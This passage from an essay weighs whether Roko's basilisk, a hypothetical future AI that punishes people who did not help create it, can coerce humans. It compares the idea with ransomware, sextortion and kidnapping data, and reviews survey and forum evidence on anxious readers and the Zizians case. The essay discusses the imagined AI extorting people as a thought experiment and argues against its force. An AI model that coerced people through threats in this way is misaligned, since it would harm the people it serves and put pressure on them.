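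Payment rates for sexual extortion are less reliable, because many victims are too ashamed to report it and surveys tend to reach those who have already looked for help. Payments are easier to measure for mass-mailed threats, in which the sender claims, usually falsely, to have filmed the recipient through a webcam. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, traced the Bitcoin addresses in 4.3 million of these emails and found that the senders had made at least $1.3 million in 11 months, or about 30 cents per email in the sample. If a typical demand was $500, roughly one email in 1,700 produced a payment. The rate per email sent was probably lower, since the senders must have sent many that the sample missed, although the revenue figure is a minimum. The scam was still profitable, because an email costs almost nothing to send and the senders never had to carry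 out the threat.

Kidnapping has no comparable rate, because families, employers and governments usually keep ransoms secret.

### What makes victims refuse

Much of the variation in ransomware payments depends on what victims would lose by refusing. In *Ransomware Economics* (2023), Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied 481 attacks known to the Dutch police or to a Dutch incident-response company. Organisations that could restore their files from backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. Insurance made no difference to how often victims paid, but insured victims who paid gave 2.8 times as much.

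These victims seem to be weighing the price against the harm, as CDT recommends. A company that has no backups and will go bankrupt without its files may well be right to pay. A high payment rate is therefore poor evidence of irrationality, even in ordinary extortion.

The FBI discourages ransomware payments and warns victims of sexual extortion that paying rarely stops the demands. North Carolina and Florida go further and forbid public agencies to pay ransomware demands. In July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A ban gives victims another reason to refuse, and attackers can know in advance that those victims are unlikely to pay. There is little evidence so far on whether the American bans have reduced attacks.

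Governments have a longer record of refusing to pay kidnappers, and researchers disagree about how well it works. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no sign that refusing concessions protected Americans and Britons from capture, but refusing did seem to lead to more hostage deaths. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of continental Europeans were freed, compared with 25 percent of Americans.

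Both findings could be true. If kidnappers take whichever foreigner they can catch, one country's ransom payments encourage kidnappings in general, and another country's refusal to pay does little to protect its own citizens. The same thing happened in the threat game when the blackmailer could not tell refusers from payers. Refusing is also harder for the people closest to the victim. In 2015 the United States kept its policy of making no concessions but assured hostages' families that it did not intend to prosecute them for paying.

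### Why the basilisk is a weaker threat

All these victims know that somebody is threatening them. A company that opens a ransom note can see that its files are locked, and it knows how much the attackers want and by when. It can ask other victims whether the gang kept its word. A relative of a hostage can demand proof that the hostage is alive. The target of the basilisk has to supply the threat, its terms and the evidence for it herself, including how much to give, and if she gives money, nobody confirms that it was enough.

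The harm the basilisk threatens is also much further away. Ransomware can close a business within days, whereas the basilisk's punishment depends on an AI that may never exist. Such a threat is unlikely to get more compliance than a locked computer, and even with locked computers, about half of the organisations in Sophos's survey refused to pay. The webcam emails are a closer comparison because they rely on the recipient's imagination, but unlike the basilisk, they state a price and a deadline.

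Still, ordinary extortion can't settle the irrationality claim, because someone might resist criminals sensibly but be particularly vulnerable to threats they construct in their own head. Evidence of that would have to come from people who have encountered the basilisk argument.

### The nightmares and the ban

The evidence of distress from 2010 starts with a remark by Roko. He anticipated the objection that nobody could take the possibility of punishment seriously enough to be motivated by it, and answered that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been severely worried and had suffered terrible nightmares. This is a second-hand report about one person, and it doesn't answer the objection, because worry and nightmares don't show that the threat moved the person to act.

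Yudkowsky quoted the remark in his reply when he banned the post. He wanted to spare people nightmares and to keep them from giving a distant blackmailer a motive.

The ban made the idea famous. According to LessWrong's article on the basilisk, an anonymous RationalWiki editor inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that the forum's users believed the argument. Because users could not discuss it on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The article points out that outlets that described LessWrong users as seriously concerned cited no evidence beyond the moderation.

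Yudkowsky later wrote that he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured would immediately publish it. Given what Roko believed, publishing was reckless, and readers had nothing to gain from seeing the idea. So the ban is weak evidence that Yudkowsky believed the argument and no evidence that other users did. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten by it". Gwern, a long-standing user, reported that only a few people on LessWrong seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they didn't know any such people.

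*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article that treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, says the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Although the uproar is easy to document, the anxiety is harder to measure, and neither Gwern's impression nor the story of the nightmares shows how many people were frightened.

### How many readers worried, and for how long

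A 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers, including many who had moved on to other blogs, devoted a section to the basilisk. About 1,500 people answered most of the section's questions. Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people (5.1 percent) said yes, 339 said yes but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 said no.

Even 5 percent may be too high, because around that many people will agree to almost anything in a survey, as a joke or by mistake. The organiser regretted not including an absurd control question. Eight of those who called the argument correct had also said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was.

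Fear was more common than belief. Of 1,606 people, 331 (20.6 percent) had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though 189 of them added that they worried about everything. The survey also asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it:

| Longest time spent worrying | Number of people |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or longer | 13 |

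Of the 804 people who had worried about the basilisk at all, 88 percent had never worried for longer than about an hour. But 13 people, less than 1 percent of all respondents, had worried for a month or longer, four of them for years. For those 13, the worry may have been a serious illness or a large part of one. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have been anxious about the basilisk, and those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely.

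The survey's data on donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give some evidence about compliance. Respondents who thought Roko's argument correct were about twice as likely as the others to have donated. But their donations came to roughly 5 percent of the total reported, about the same as their share of respondents. These 75 people had given $6,601 altogether, an average of $88 each, whereas Roko's AI was supposed to want all of their disposable income. People who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated, and their most common gift was $10.

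These differences don't show that fear caused the donations. People who can worry about the basilisk probably worry about AI in general, and people with that worry are likely to donate to the institute anyway. The amounts were also self-reported, so a single dishonest answer could distort the comparison.

The survey may also have missed the people whom the idea hurt most, because they had left the community or avoided the questions, although only eight people skipped the first basilisk question and then answered the one that followed the section. The survey is ten years old, and AI has become far more capable since then, so the thought of a superintelligence may now frighten people it would not have frightened in 2016.

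### People who stay frightened

Later evidence comes mostly from people who wrote to LessWrong because they were distressed about acausal extortion. Raemon, a moderator of the forum, reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that the moderators heard from a new user with such worries about once a month. Other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would reply with an edge case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon came to think that no amount of explanation would satisfy these people. He described an anxiety loop in which every attempt to settle the question keeps the worry going.

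One reader of that post had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. He had spent the previous days trying to confront his fears by reading about them, and felt stuck. He worried most that he might already have thought about a blackmailer in too much detail. Raemon had recommended an essay as a calmer way to think about acausal trade, but it had made things a little scarier for the reader. He thought ignoring acausal threats was a good idea but could not find a satisfactory way to let go of them.

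In a thread some months earlier, another newcomer asked whether an alien with a powerful AI could extort people acausally. He admitted to being somewhat caught in a loop of this kind, but said that knowing this didn't help because he wanted concrete arguments. When a commenter objected that he couldn't say what the alien wanted from him, he replied that this was irrelevant. He feared that merely understanding the mechanism had put him in danger.

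Raemon suggested sleep, exercise, time with friends and, for persistent and intrusive worry, a therapist or psychiatrist. He guessed that symptoms needing medical attention play a part in more than 30 percent of cases lasting over a month. A commenter pointed out that a therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon said he didn't know what works, since he had never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried.

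### The argument from disturbed readers

In April 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Horosphere used such cases to argue that the basilisk may work on humans. Horosphere wrote that many people are deeply disturbed by it, and that a good number remain so after reading elaborate arguments that acausal extortion fails. They stay disturbed even though people usually discount distant and strange possibilities and they don't want the AI to exist. Some of them seem likely to act on their fear, so an AI could expect its threat to have an effect.

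This is probably the best case for the irrationality claim from the reports. It starts from how people react, so it doesn't depend on the basilisk being a sound argument. It also fits what Raemon saw, and some psychology supports it, since people do respond to dreadful possibilities without paying much attention to how likely they are.

The newcomer who was afraid of the alien and the reader who had worried for ten months both suffered, but no blackmailer controlled them or gained anything from them. The newcomer could not have complied even if he had wanted to, because he had no idea what the alien would demand. The reader thought it best to ignore acausal threats.

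Belief doesn't guarantee compliance either. In the 2016 survey, the people who accepted Roko's argument gave no more than their share of the donations. Someone might also half-reject the argument and still do something to be safe, so compliance is worth looking for directly.

The nearest thing to a report of real acausal blackmail comes from the user Horosphere. Asked whether anyone was really being blackmailed in this way, Horosphere answered that some people were trying to appease the basilisk, and that the post could be regarded as such an attempt. In another comment, Horosphere wrote that the basilisk would be a reason not to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even for someone able to contribute. If these statements are sincere, the idea has changed what at least one person is willing to do, which should count against the claim that acausal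 threats never influence anyone.

But this is weak evidence for a flaw that nobody can escape. The statement about alignment concerns work the user may never have been able to do, and writing a forum post is a small concession. Horosphere has since withdrawn many of the comments. The user's account of becoming worried also doesn't fit a universal weakness very well. Horosphere at first dismissed the basilisk, with some unease, for reasons based on CDT, and found that it made sense only after learning about FDT. That sounds like someone who was persuaded by a disputed theory and might not have become worried with a different view of it.

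The word "inevitably" is harder to justify, because a handful of frightened people can show only that some people are vulnerable. A forum for people interested in AI attracts worried people, and those who think briefly about the basilisk and move on have no reason to post. Their absence makes the idea look more powerful than it is. Raemon said that he knew about 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't worried about extortion. They are a selected group too, since they are one moderator's acquaintances, and people whom the subject terrified might have left his circle. Even so, they are enough to refute the idea that everyone who understands acausal threats succumbs to them.

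Horosphere might reply that the calm majority haven't thought deeply enough about the subject. That reply makes the claim very hard to test, because anyone who stays calm can be dismissed as not having understood. The reply is also doubtful for people who work on acausal trade and know the theory better than most of those who fear it.

If the fear is part of an anxiety loop, reassurance fails because seeking it helps keep the loop going. The same would happen if the person feared an illness or a stove left on, so the failure of counterarguments doesn't show that the threat has special force. A commenter in another of Horosphere's threads conceded that acausal extortion might work on someone "neurotically committed" to becoming a target, but probably not on most other people.

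### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most alarming stories about the basilisk concern Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI risk and gathered a small group of followers, often called the Zizians. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam, *New York Times*, 2025) reported that LaSota and her followers were in jail and that six people were dead. The allegations include the killings of a landlord, a US Border Patrol agent and the parents of group member Michelle Zajko. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025) quoted Zajko denying that she and her friends were a murder cult or had murdered six people.

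There is reasonable evidence that the basilisk preoccupied LaSota. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* described her as obsessed with it. *The Zizians*, an earlier page Mojave wrote to warn people away from the group, said LaSota had written on her blog that she had spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks". Mojave is a hostile and pseudonymous source, but the phrase comes from LaSota's own account.

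None of this is evidence that LaSota obeyed an imagined AI, and claiming that the basilisk caused the deaths would be a much larger leap. She also held unusual and strict views about veganism, punishment and the two halves of the brain, and had bitter quarrels with other people working on AI risk, so the influence of one thought experiment would be hard to isolate even with a full account of her life. Mojave thought that LaSota had resolved her anxiety by trying to become a basilisk herself, and pointed to her support for holding trials after superintelligence arrives to punish people who had eaten meat. If Mojave is right, she had taken the role of the blackmailer rather than the target.

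The doctrine that Mojave attributed to the Zizians also opposes compliance. By this account, they based their conduct on FDT and concluded that surrender is never valid, because coercing someone who always fights back isn't worth attempting. FDT contains no such rule. Mojave objected that, in practice, refusing to surrender deters nobody if you can't make the coercer worse off for fighting, and can get you imprisoned or killed.
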